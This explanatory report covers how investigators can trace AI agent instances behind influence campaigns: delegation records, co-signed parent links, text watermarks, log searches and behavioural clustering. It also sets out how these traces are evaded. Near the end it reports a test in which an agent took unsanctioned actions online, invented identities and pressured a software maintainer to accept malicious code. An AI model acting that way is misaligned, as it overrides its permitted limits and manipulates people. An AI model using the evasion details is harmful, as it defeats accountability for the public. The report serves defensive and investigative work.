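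Prakash tested the protocol with six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but missed attempts to delegate beyond the permitted depth and attempts to leave the purpose blank. Rejecting blank purposes offers limited protection, because an operator could write "market research" and pass. In ten runs with a real language model, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of an average run time of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%.

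A token that carries all the evidence is useful only if somebody keeps a copy. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant keep its own records instead, so that only a small amount of shared context has to pass between them. The user's software records the instruction, the agent's side records delegations and actions, and each outside service records what reached it. Each record carries a shared trace ID and the ID of the event that led to it. A delegation record also identifies the two agents, the permission passed on and when that permission expires.

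The investigator would collect records from Acme and Birch and join them on the trace ID. If Acme had deleted its delegation records, Birch's would still show that writer 637 was part of a larger piece of work and which other writers worked on it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz don't rely on an agent alone to report its own behaviour. In their design, a separate auditing service signs the records and registers them in a transparency log, where entries can be added but not removed. The log returns a receipt, after which neither company can deny that the record existed at the time of registration or claim that its contents were different. To keep conversations private, the auditing service can register only a hash of the record. This evidence of timing would matter a great deal in a dispute, because a company might otherwise fabricate favourable logs after a scandal.

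One drawback of the shared context is that it shows Birch which of Acme's agents took part and roughly how the work was organised. Acme could replace the chain with an opaque code at the boundary and keep the key in its own records, but an investigator would then need Acme's help to go further. The design also cannot deal with a service that refuses to record anything, or with companies that all conspire. It remains an outline with placeholder field names, and its first version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

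### A signed record of each output

None of these schemes requires a deployer to sign what an instance produced. An investigator who starts from a message needs that too, because even a perfect record of which instances led to writer 637 is no use without evidence that writer 637 wrote the message. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a signed record for each output that also contains the link to the parent instance.

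Birch's software would create the record after writer 637 finished its text and before the text left Birch. The record would include the identifiers of the instance and the system, the deployer's name, the times of creation and expiry, a reference to the parent, the number of ancestors, a hash of the text and a random number used only once. Birch's software would then sign the whole record. The AI agent would not hold the signing key or fill in the signed fields, so an attacker who took over the agent couldn't alter them.

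To check the record, a verifier looks up Birch's public key in a registry of known deployers and confirms that nobody has revoked it. It then checks the signature and the dates, hashes the text it received, and compares the result with the hash in the record. A match shows that Birch released exactly this text. If the verifier keeps a list of the random numbers it has seen, it can also reject a record that someone has copied and presented again. Connecting a message to its record after someone has posted and edited it is a separate problem.

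### Three ways to sign the parent link

Liu and Yu compare three ways of proving the parent link. The simplest is a signed linked list, in which each record includes the hash of its parent's record:

previous hash = SHA-256(parent's record)

Hood's draft uses the same method to expose forged or missing entries among a single agent's records. Here the chain links the records of different agents, so writer 637's record would contain the hash of manager 13's record, which would contain the hash of the root's.

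The Merkle variant replaces the parent's hash with one hash that covers all the ancestors. Software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. A company can then prove that a particular ancestor belongs to the chain without presenting every record. For a chain of eight records, three extra hashes are enough. But an investigator normally wants the whole chain, in which case the variant offers little beyond the linked list.

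In both of these designs, only the child's deployer signs the link. The third design, a co-signed graph, also requires the parent's deployer to sign whenever the link crosses from one company to another. Both companies sign the same statement:

statement = (protocol label, hash of parent's record, child's record)

valid link = Sign(Acme's key, statement) and Sign(Birch's key, statement)

The protocol label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in a different system. The statement includes the child's full record, with the list of signatures still empty. Because the record contains the hash of the text, Acme's signature covers this particular text as well as the relationship. Birch then signs the completed record.

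### Why a stolen key can claim any parent

Suppose a thief steals Birch's signing key and wants propaganda to look like it came from a newspaper that uses Acme. The thief needs a record from one of the newspaper's instances, which may well have travelled with an earlier task. The thief computes its hash, puts the hash into a new record for the propaganda, and signs that record with Birch's key. Under the linked list, every check succeeds, and the newspaper appears to be the parent of an instance it never created. The Merkle variant has the same weakness, because the thief can compute the combined hash too.

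The co-signed graph also requires Acme's signature on the same record. The thief can't make one, so the verifier rejects the link. Liu and Yu express the difference as a game in which the attacker holds a child deployer's key and may collect genuine signatures on legitimate links. The attacker wins if a verifier accepts a link to a parent at another company whose deployer did not sign the link. The attacker wins with probability 1 against the linked list and the Merkle variant. To win against the co-signed graph, the attacker would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same hash, and the probability of either is negligible.

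Co-signing also stops a dishonest deployer, which already holds its own key, from inventing parents at other companies. But Acme's signature is useful only if Acme's software checks each request against its own log of what manager 13 asked for. If Acme signed every request it received, the thief could get the signature needed to fake a link.

The benefit is limited to links between companies, as the outcomes for different stolen keys show:

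| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's deployer | Claim any parent at another company | Succeeds | Fails |
| Parent's deployer | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| Any one deployer | Rewrite the end of a chain that lies within that deployer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both deployers | Invent a link between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

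The Agent Identity Protocol does better in this comparison than Liu and Yu's table of rival systems suggests. They mark it as having no co-signature from the parent, which is accurate in the sense that two parties never sign the same link. But in Prakash's account the delegating agent signs the block that identifies the recipient, so a thief with only the recipient's key could not invent a parent. The protocol does not require the recipient to agree to the link, so a parent could name an agent at another company that had never accepted the work. Prakash also offers no defence once a thief has an agent's key. The hash of the result comes from the agent, whereas in Liu and Yu's design it comes from the deployer's software.

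Co-signing requires Acme to be online and willing to sign. If Acme refuses or takes too long, the delegation fails. In Liu and Yu's live test, the parent's deployer signed after the child had produced its text. A writer that sent ten separate messages would presumably need ten co-signatures, unless the deployers agreed that one record could cover a whole session. Liu and Yu's prototype has a label for session-wide records but does not yet enforce it.

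### What the tests showed

Liu and Yu first tried to get false chains past their software. They used four kinds of alteration:

- adding a record with no genuine parent
- removing a record from the middle and joining the ends
- moving a record into another chain
- changing an ancestor after it had children

A fifth test created more children than a parent was allowed. The researchers ran all five tests 1,000 times against each of the three designs, for 15,000 attempts. They then repeated the first four with the checks on the output record switched on, for another 12,000. The software accepted none of the 27,000 altered records.

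With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.38% for each combination of design and attack. This limit applies only to the listed kinds of attack, and a new kind could still succeed. The tests show that the program carries out its checks correctly, but they do not replace the argument about stolen keys, which rests on the mathematics of signatures.

The fifth test is especially relevant to influence campaigns. A manager that starts 50 writers creates 50 valid links, all of which pass a signature check. To prevent this, a deployer has to sign a limit on the number of children a manager can create, and a verifier has to keep count. If Acme had set manager 13's limit at ten, a verifier that kept count would have rejected the eleventh writer. The count would have to include writers from every company the manager used, but Liu and Yu's verifiers do not share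 information about the links they have checked.

They then ran a complete task on a laptop, with separate programs playing the parent's deployer, the child's deployer and a provider of tools. The parent found the child agent through a public description of its services, the child used a tool, and a small language model wrote the text. Each of the three conditions had 30 tasks:

| Evidence | Mean time | 95th percentile | Size of evidence | Claim made with only the child's key |
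|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | 0 bytes | No evidence to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All 60 tasks with evidence passed the full set of checks. Co-signing appeared to add 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%. But the linked list was 13.1 milliseconds slower than co-signing, even though it requires fewer signatures and no reply from the parent. Ordinary variation in the rest of the task probably explains this, especially variation in the model's writing time, which averaged 681.3 milliseconds with co-signing. With 30 tasks per condition, differences this small are weak evidence that one method is slower than another.

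Timing the individual steps gives a better idea of the overhead. Creating the co-signed evidence took 11.6 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 16.7. The ancestry checks alone, measured separately on chains five levels deep, took 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph, which is the expected order. The co-signed graph is about 20 times slower than the linked list here, but half a millisecond is still far too short to notice next to the time a model takes to write.

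A larger test used three rented machines in separate Amazon data centres, one for each deployer's signing software and one to coordinate. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Creating the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average and the complete check took 5.015, so an investigator could check a thousand such paths in about five seconds. The software also rejected a reused record, a parent missing from the registry and a revoked key, and it produced no record when the parent refused to sign.

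These machines were part of one experiment on a private network. The timings exclude encrypted connections and the specialised services where companies usually keep their keys. Two real companies on different continents would take longer to exchange signatures, but probably still much less time than it takes to write a message. Getting the companies to agree on a format and keep their signing services running for each other's customers looks harder than exchanging signatures quickly.

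### What the proof depends on

All of this evidence depends on the deployers' software accurately recording what it sends. If Birch's software signed the hash of a harmless greeting but sent propaganda, the record would still be valid. An investigator would notice that the propaganda had no matching record, but could not prove from the signatures where it came from.

Somebody also has to control who may join the registry of deployers. If anyone could enrol, the operator of a campaign could register two invented companies, have each co-sign the other's links, and present a flawless chain that led to no real company. Reece considers part of this problem unavoidable because, however keys are distributed, some initial act has to tie a key to a real organisation. This need happen only once for each organisation, because its earlier keys can sign its later ones.

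Two deployers that collude can sign any link between them, which defeats the designs entirely. A stolen key also stays dangerous until every verifier learns that its owner has revoked it, and Liu and Yu's prototype has no system for telling them. In high-stakes cases, an investigator should ask when each company last checked for revoked keys.

Co-signing prevents false links, but links can still be missing even when every deployer is honest. Manager 13 could open an ordinary customer account at Birch and request writers through it, with no delegation record attached. Birch would then honestly record 50 root instances. Reece's draft treats this case separately, because its requirements cover only the authority that an agent presents, and an agent with another means of access need not present any. Birch could prevent this only by refusing agents' requests that arrive without a chain, which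 would require it to recognise that a request came from an agent.

### How much of this is in use

According to Dalugoda, the 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 deployed agent systems and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. At most one of the 30 could therefore have used signed requests to prove which instance created it, and possibly none could, because a signed request need not contain a parent link.

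Many companies can't yet distinguish their own agents from one another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The rest let their agents use credentials that belong to people. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and all of them lacked authentication. The protocol now includes OAuth as an option.

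Current standards for identifying programs, combined with OAuth, can establish which program is making a request. Otsuka and colleagues describe the payments company Block as running a full set of these standards, but they found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of several delegations trace the authority back to a person. The IETF's July 2026 draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* also lists the lack of a portable audit trail among the gaps in existing standards.

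A participant told the OAuth working group's June 2026 meeting that they had used Claude to count the drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months and found 32, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and the participant complained that there was too much for one person to read. That month the group received a new charter that explicitly covers agents acting for users.

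*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal with the most institutional support. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and the IETF's working group on the identity of running programs had adopted it by September. Human Delegation Provenance was still an individual submission in October. Kasselman and colleagues explain how to apply existing standards, including the OAuth family, and do not define a new protocol. The first links between companies will therefore probably be nested `act` fields, which a recipient can rely on only if it trusts the server that issued the token.

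## How a post or message is tied to the instance that wrote it

The example of the 1,021-instance campaign began after the investigator had established that writer 637 produced the reported message. A real investigation starts from a post, a private message or an account, which may contain nothing that identifies the instance behind it.

An agent's software can link a post to the instance that wrote it by sending the platform an identifier along with the post. The deployer can also attach signed data to the content or hide a number in the wording. If nobody did any of this, the deployer can still search its logs for the text.

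### An identifier sent with the post

Many platforms let programs post through an interface built for software. The program sends a short block of structured text that contains the account and the words to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest including the instance's ID, which would be technically easy because the request is already text. A request from writer 637 might contain:

```
{
  "account": "anna_k_1987",
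  "text": "I work nights at the hospital, and ...",
  "instance": "birch-2:w637",
  "root": "acme-7:r",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The platform would store these fields with the post. Chan and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement for scam phone calls, in which the telephone company saves each sub-agent's ID in its record of the call. An investigator who had a post's web address could then get the identifier from the platform in one lookup. The platform could also search for the root identifier and find every other post on its service that carried it, even if different deployers ran the instances that wrote them. Ordinary readers would not see these fields unless the platform displayed them.

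The deployer's signature has to cover the text and the account as well as the identifiers. Otherwise, someone could copy a genuine identifier onto a different post. Liu and Yu propose a signed record of each output, which could prevent this if it also included the account.

An operator can easily avoid sending an identifier in the first place. An agent that controls a web browser can type into the same box as a human user, or a person can paste in the text. Chan and colleagues also point out that anyone can write a connector between an AI system and a service that doesn't ask for an ID. This method will therefore mostly catch careless operators, unless platforms refuse or slow down agents without an ID.

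Many legitimate users would not want every platform to know who they are. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent. The platform would then store only a code, which an authorised investigator could take to the intermediary.

### Signed metadata attached to the content

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed statements about origin to a piece of content in a bundle called a manifest. If Birch's system made a profile picture for writer 637's account, Birch's software could add a manifest with the company's name, the date and a pointer to the instance's ID. The manifest would also contain a hash of the picture, and Birch would sign the whole manifest. If somebody moved the manifest to a different picture, the hash would not match that picture.

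Anyone who has the file can read the manifest and check the signature without asking Birch or the platform. This would show which instance of Birch's system made the picture, but the investigator would still need Birch's records to find the user. Chan and colleagues add that a deployer could link manifests together cryptographically, which would let an investigator verify a long exchange as a whole.

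Metadata is easy to lose because it sits beside the content. A screenshot of a picture contains none of the original's metadata, and a platform may discard the metadata when it resizes an upload. Text loses it even more easily, since copying a paragraph into a post normally carries over only the words. C2PA is therefore more useful for a campaign's pictures, audio and video than for its messages. An investigator can't conclude anything from a missing manifest, because plenty of honest content has none.

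### How a watermark holds a number

A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying and pasting. A multi-bit watermark contains a number, which could be an instance's identifier or the number of an entry in the deployer's table of identifiers.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters of English on average. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, describe a method that uses these scores to store one bit (a 0 or a 1) in each token:

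1. The deployer's software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. If the next bit is 1, the software raises the score of every token in the half for 1. It then picks the token with the highest score.
3. To read the message later, software with the same key repeats each split and notes which half each token came from.

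Reading the bits requires the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. Some bits will be wrong, because the model sometimes gives one word such a high score that raising the scores of others makes no difference. For example, after "the United States of", nearly every model will write "America", whichever half of the vocabulary that word is in.

To correct these errors, the method encodes a 24-bit message as a 127-bit string. Any two valid strings differ in at least 35 places, so a string with up to 17 wrong bits is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, and the software can identify the right one.

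An *n*-bit number can distinguish 2ⁿ instances, so 30 bits are enough for a billion. But a deployer that started a billion instances a day would use up even 32-bit numbers in just over four days, and would need 39 bits to give every instance in a year its own number. It could instead put the root instance's number in each message. This would save about 10 bits if the average root had 1,000 descendants, and every message in a campaign would contain the same number.

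### Why a short post holds few bits

A post of 280 characters has about 70 tokens. A deployer who wants to store 30 bits in it has little more than two tokens for each bit, which leaves almost no room for errors.

In many schemes, each token provides evidence about only one bit, which the software chooses pseudorandomly. Some bits then get several tokens and others get none. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMark*, derive a length at which every bit probably gets at least one. For a message of *L* bits and an acceptable risk δ of missing any of them, the text needs

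*n* ≥ *L* × ln(*L*/δ)

usable tokens. For 30 bits and a 5% risk, that is 192 tokens, or nearly three posts of 280 characters. One token per bit is still weak evidence, because any token may have fallen in the wrong half.

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) makes each token provide weak evidence about as many as ten bits. In one test with 16-bit messages in 50 tokens, moving from one bit per token to ten raised the share of messages recovered in full from 3.0% to 25.6%. The paper also adds error correction that gives more weight to bits where the evidence clearly favours one value. In its main test, on a different model, the complete method recovered 76.0%. That is a good result for so short a text, but 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 instances.

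### How many messages researchers recovered

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an investigator would want. It stored 30 bits in 200 tokens (about 150 words) and recovered all 30 from 95.8% of texts. Reading the bits requires a language model as well as the key, but a smaller model from the same family is enough.

The following results are for text that nobody edited. A message counts as recovered only if every bit is correct.

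| Method | Message | Text length | Recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 16 bits | 50 tokens | 76.0% |
| Janas and colleagues, ordinary models | 24 bits | 127 tokens | 97.5–100% |
| Janas and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | 24 bits | 127 tokens | 61.6–76.4% |
| Park and colleagues | 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 36 bits | 200 tokens | 91.7% |
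| Park and colleagues | 64 bits | 500 tokens | 89.3% |

The gap between the two rows for Janas and colleagues matters in practice because most campaigns would use an instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning is the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it makes the model's wording more predictable. Janas and colleagues also tested a variant that recovered 90.2–96.3% on the same instruction-tuned models, but adding or deleting a single word can misalign it with the text.

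Results also depend on how strongly the watermark influences the choice of words. Janas and colleagues quote a 94.0% recovery rate for a 2025 method by Qu and colleagues, with 32 bits in 200 tokens. When Park and colleagues retested that method on another model, with a weaker influence, the recovery rate was 17.1%. A stronger influence makes the number easier to read but tends to make the writing worse, which a deployer with paying customers may not accept.

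### What paraphrase and translation do to the number

A campaign's operator can run each message through another model before posting it. The recovery rates then fall sharply, even for the best methods. All of these texts were 200 tokens long:

| Method | Message | Change to the text | Recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 16 bits | Synonyms for 10% of tokens | 86.0% |
| Park and colleagues | 32 bits | Synonyms for 10% of tokens | 32.1% |
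| Park and colleagues | 16 bits | Paraphrase by a rewriting model | 49.0% |
| Park and colleagues | 16 bits | Translation into French and back | 36.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 18 bits | Paraphrase by a rewriting model | 37.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 18 bits | Rewriting designed to defeat watermarks | 8.7–22.7% |

Guo and colleagues switched off their error correction for these tests, so the complete method should do somewhat better.

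Some papers report the share of individual bits that survive, which makes the results look much better than the share of messages recovered in full. Zhu and colleagues stored 32 bits in 300 tokens and read 90% of the bits correctly after a mild paraphrase. If the errors were independent, all 32 bits would be correct only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). *MirrorMark* (2026) tested several methods with 36 bits in 400 tokens. After paraphrase, they read between 51% and 62% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

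Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging results in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*. They tested seven methods, including their own, by embedding 32 bits in texts of 250 to 350 tokens. After they deleted or replaced 10% of the words, almost none of the 32-bit messages could be recovered intact. After GPT-5 mini paraphrased the texts, the recovered bits were no more accurate than random guesses.

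Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test the methods of Park or Guo, which appeared later. But they used an instruction-tuned model, a watermark weak enough to preserve the writing, and a capable modern paraphraser, so their results are probably a better guide to what would happen with a commercial chatbot.

Watermarks are easier to recover from longer texts. When Guo and colleagues extended the texts to 5,000 tokens, over 98% of bits survived each of the four rewriting attacks designed to defeat watermarks. Few posts are that long, but 25 posts of 200 tokens from one account would total 5,000 tokens. An investigator could probably combine them if they all contained the same number, which is another reason to store the root instance's number rather than the writer's.

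### Numbers read from unmarked text

Text without a watermark can also produce a false link to an instance. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most earlier decoders return a message from any text, including text that a person wrote. If a deployer has issued a billion of the 1.07 billion possible 30-bit numbers, a random result has a 93% chance of matching a real instance, and the decoder would then link the post to someone who had nothing to do with it.

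Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, found that one earlier method falsely detected a watermark in over 90% of unmarked texts. Their method repeats the hidden message in separate blocks of text. The decoder recovers the message by a vote among the blocks, then checks whether enough of them match what that message should have produced. When 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, the method detected 96.5% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked ones. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for checking one suspicious message, but a scan of a million human-written posts would produce 20,000 false alarms.

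A deployer can reduce the risk of false links by adding check bits, which must agree with the rest of the message. Each check bit halves the chance that a random number will pass. Ten check bits would leave about 1,000 false links in a million unmarked posts, and twenty would leave about one. But adding twenty check bits to a 30-bit number makes the message 50 bits long. Park and colleagues recovered 48-bit messages from only 57.8% of 200-token texts, and they needed 400 tokens to reach 92.8%.

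Only someone with the secret key can read the number. Any platform given the key could also forge marked text, so the deployer would do better to keep the key and check messages on request. An investigator who doesn't know which company's system wrote a message would then have to ask each likely deployer.

### Searching the deployer's logs

In a log search, an investigator sends the message to a deployer, which checks its logs to see whether any of its instances wrote it. The deployer can store a hash of each output instead of the text, then hash the investigator's message and look for a match. Only the deployer can run the search, but it requires no cooperation from the platform and no mark or extra data in the message.

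An exact match is strong evidence when the text is long and distinctive. A reply such as "I completely agree" could match thousands of unrelated instances. A hash of the whole text no longer matches if even one character changes, which can happen by accident when the platform alters the quotation marks or the operator's software adds the recipient's name. The deployer can avoid some of these mismatches by removing punctuation and extra spaces and converting the text to lowercase before it computes the hash.

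Hashing every run of eight consecutive words would allow a match after heavier editing. A 60-word message contains 53 such runs, and changing one word affects at most eight of them. If an operator changed 10% of the words at random, each run would have a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of being unchanged, so about 23 runs would still match. With 30% of the words changed, about three would match, and a thorough paraphrase could leave none.

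Translating a post outside the deployer's service also removes every run of matching text. The deployer could translate the post back and look for outputs with a similar meaning, but many honest users write about the same political subjects, so matches might give the investigator a list of instances to examine but would be weak evidence against any one of them. If the operator used the deployer's own system to translate the post, the log would contain the translated text, and an ordinary search would find it.

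A log search can also find the wrong instance. If a journalist asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a propaganda post, the corrected text will be in the deployer's logs and may match the post almost perfectly. The deployer should compare the time of each match with the time of publication and check whether the text was already in the prompt. A genuine match identifies the instance that wrote the post, but the account that published it may belong to someone who copied the text from elsewhere.

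### Accounts and instances do not match one to one

One instance can run many accounts. For example, it could post as a nurse, reply as a retired teacher and then praise both from a third account. Many instances can also share an account, perhaps because the operator starts a new instance every morning or assigns fifty to answer the replies to a popular post. An investigator who has tied one post to an instance therefore can't assume that the same instance wrote the account's other posts, or that it used only that account.

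The mismatch limits what a platform or a deployer can do alone. If the platform suspends the nurse's account, writer 637 can still use the other two. If Birch shuts down writer 637, another instance can log in to the same accounts and continue. A platform that stores an identifier only with each account will miss later changes of instance, so it needs to store one with each post.

If individual posts carry identifiers, an investigator can start from one account, see which instances posted through it, and search for the other accounts those instances used. This is more direct than grouping accounts by their behaviour, but it can mislead if a campaign posts through a stolen account. The account's history will include instances that its real owner used for ordinary work, so the investigator should follow only the posts made after the theft.

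In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced AI models, one agent used several identities on a small scale. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

The most serious of these actions was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source software project. According to the institute's statement, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Judging by the comments alone, the maintainer could have mistaken the identities for several people who wanted the same change. An instance identifier stored with each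 comment would have shown that one agent wrote them all.

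## How instances are grouped by behaviour when no link was recorded

Suppose manager 13 requests its 50 writers through ten ordinary customer accounts at Birch, so that no record links them. The writers will still resemble one another, because they received nearly the same instructions, started at about the same time and wrote about the same election. An investigator can infer from these resemblances that the 50 instances have a common origin.

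A link inferred from similar behaviour contains less information than a parent link. The similarity suggests only that the same person was behind both instances, or that two people used the same instructions. The clusters that Anthropic and OpenAI have published are groups of user accounts and don't show which instance created which.

### What a deployer can compare

A deployer's logs can contain the instructions given to every instance on its service, and these are often the best evidence. Suppose each writer receives the same 400 words of instructions, followed by 20 words about one voter. Birch's software can split each prompt into runs of eight consecutive words, as in a log search, and then calculate

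similarity = runs that appear in both prompts / different runs in the two prompts together

Each prompt contains 413 runs. Two writers' prompts share 393 runs and contain 433 distinct runs in total, so their similarity is 393/433, or 0.91. Prompts from two unrelated customers who each asked for a political message would normally score close to zero.

An operator could lower the score by having a model reword the instructions for every writer, but many don't bother. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes files of instructions that operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The format of a request can also be distinctive. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories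 and 1,500 image prompts, which matches 100 batches. A search for that format could connect the accounts even if each had a different name and address.

Registration and payment details can also connect accounts. In a case of suspected Chinese espionage, OpenAI (2025) noted that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A shared payment card would be strong evidence, since strangers rarely use the same one. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, especially since many operators connect through a VPN, a service that replaces the user's address with its own.

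If fifty instances start within a few seconds of one another, one program probably started them all. Shared working hours are much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong company. Their users wrote prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland business hours. These clues helped to locate the operators, but they also fit a huge number of innocent people, so they can't show that any two accounts belong together.

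A deployer can also look for instances that share an invented biography, a list of target accounts or custom software. As with prompts, a match is stronger evidence when few unrelated users would have produced it. Two unrelated users might both invent a nurse who supports higher public spending, but they are unlikely to give the nurse the same name, home town and dead brother by chance.

### What a platform can compare

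A platform can see posts from every deployer's instances, including instances that operators run on their own machines, but it can't see the prompts. It groups instances mainly by synchronised posting, shared targets, and similar text or images.

Each similarity is much stronger evidence when combined with another. Anthropic investigated about 70 fake news websites and found that on 11 September 2025 they had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The timing would be weak evidence without the matching text. If 70 unrelated websites each published one article a day at a random time, about ten of the 2,415 possible pairs would publish within three minutes of each other on an average day. Matching text can also have an innocent explanation, because honest newspapers often print the same agency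 report. An investigator therefore has to look for similarities that a shared news source would not explain, such as common hosting.

Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for turning such signals into groups of accounts. They applied it to Twitter in five case studies, including the Hong Kong protests and the manipulation of cryptocurrency prices. The method works roughly as follows:

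1. The investigator chooses a trace that accounts leave behind, such as the posts they share, the images they upload or the order of their hashtags.
2. Software draws a network that connects each account to its traces.
3. The software gives less weight to common traces, since millions of people may share a celebrity's post.
4. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts is and connects the pairs that have traces in common.
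5. It removes the weaker connections.
6. The accounts that remain connected form groups, which an investigator then examines.

The weighting in step 3 makes a large difference. A common choice is to weight each trace by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the platform and *n* is the number that left that trace. On a platform with a million accounts, a post that 100,000 accounts shared has a weight of 2.3, while one that only 50 shared has a weight of 9.9.

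Suppose two accounts have each shared one popular post and three obscure ones, and the squared weights of each account's four posts add up to the same total. Their cosine similarity is then the sum of the squared weights of the posts they have in common, divided by that total. It is 0.02 if they have only the popular post in common, and 0.65 if they have only two of the obscure posts in common. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore connect the accounts in the second case but not in the first.

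The method needs no examples of known campaigns, so it can be used when a new one appears. But without such examples, the groups come with no error rate. Measuring one would require a complete list of the accounts in a campaign, and the lists that platforms publish contain only the accounts they caught. Investigators can estimate how many flags are right by checking a random sample of them by hand, but they can't use that sample to estimate how much of the campaign they missed.

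Campaigns run by language models weaken some of these signals more than others. Each account can post the same message in different words, so a search for copied text may find nothing. Shared targets are harder to hide, because a campaign to make a politician look unpopular has to send many accounts to that politician's posts.

### How often a match is wrong

Even an apparently accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a campaign runs 1,000 of the 1,000,000 accounts on a platform, and a detector catches 95% of the campaign's accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 campaign accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are right.

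The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of accounts that belong to the campaign, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here *p* is 0.001. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because the result would still be only 9.1%. Reducing false alarms is far more effective, and one way to do so is to require a match on two signals.

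| Test | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| One signal, 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Two independent signals, 1% false alarms each | 903 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Two signals that overlap | 903 | 999 | 47.5% |

The last row assumes that the second signal also flags a tenth of the innocent accounts flagged by the first. Such overlap is likely, because members of a fan club or volunteers for a legitimate political party share the same posts at the same times. An investigator who treats shared targets and synchronised posting as independent evidence will be far too confident in flagging such people.

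Comparing every account with every other can also produce many false links, even at a low error rate. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if the software wrongly connected one unrelated pair in a million, it would create about 500,000 false links. One false link can join two separate groups, so that a gardening club of 40 accounts is counted as part of a campaign of 300.

A match is much more likely to be correct when the investigator already has a good lead. Suppose a deployer knows that one instance belongs to a campaign and compares it with 200 unrelated instances started by the same user. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it should expect about two false matches. If the user also started 50 other instances from the campaign, the test should find 47 or 48 of them, and about 96% of its matches will be correct. But if the known instance was the user's only one in the campaign, every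 match will be false.

Comparing behaviour is more reliable for finding further instances in a known case than for searching a whole service. A tip, a reported message or an unusual file name can narrow the search to a few hundred instances before the comparison starts. The consequences of a false link depend on whether the company uses it to investigate further or to ban someone.

### What Anthropic found

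Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run over 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their content went viral.

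The service had clients in several countries and promoted different messages for each. Grouping its accounts by what they said would probably have produced one cluster per client and missed their shared operator. Anthropic could see that operator's use of Claude. Its investigators used Clio, a tool that finds patterns across many conversations, and hierarchical summarisation, which condenses individual conversations and then condenses the summaries. They also used classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's public summary names these tools but doesn't give the signals that exposed the operation or the number of instances that ran the hundred personas.

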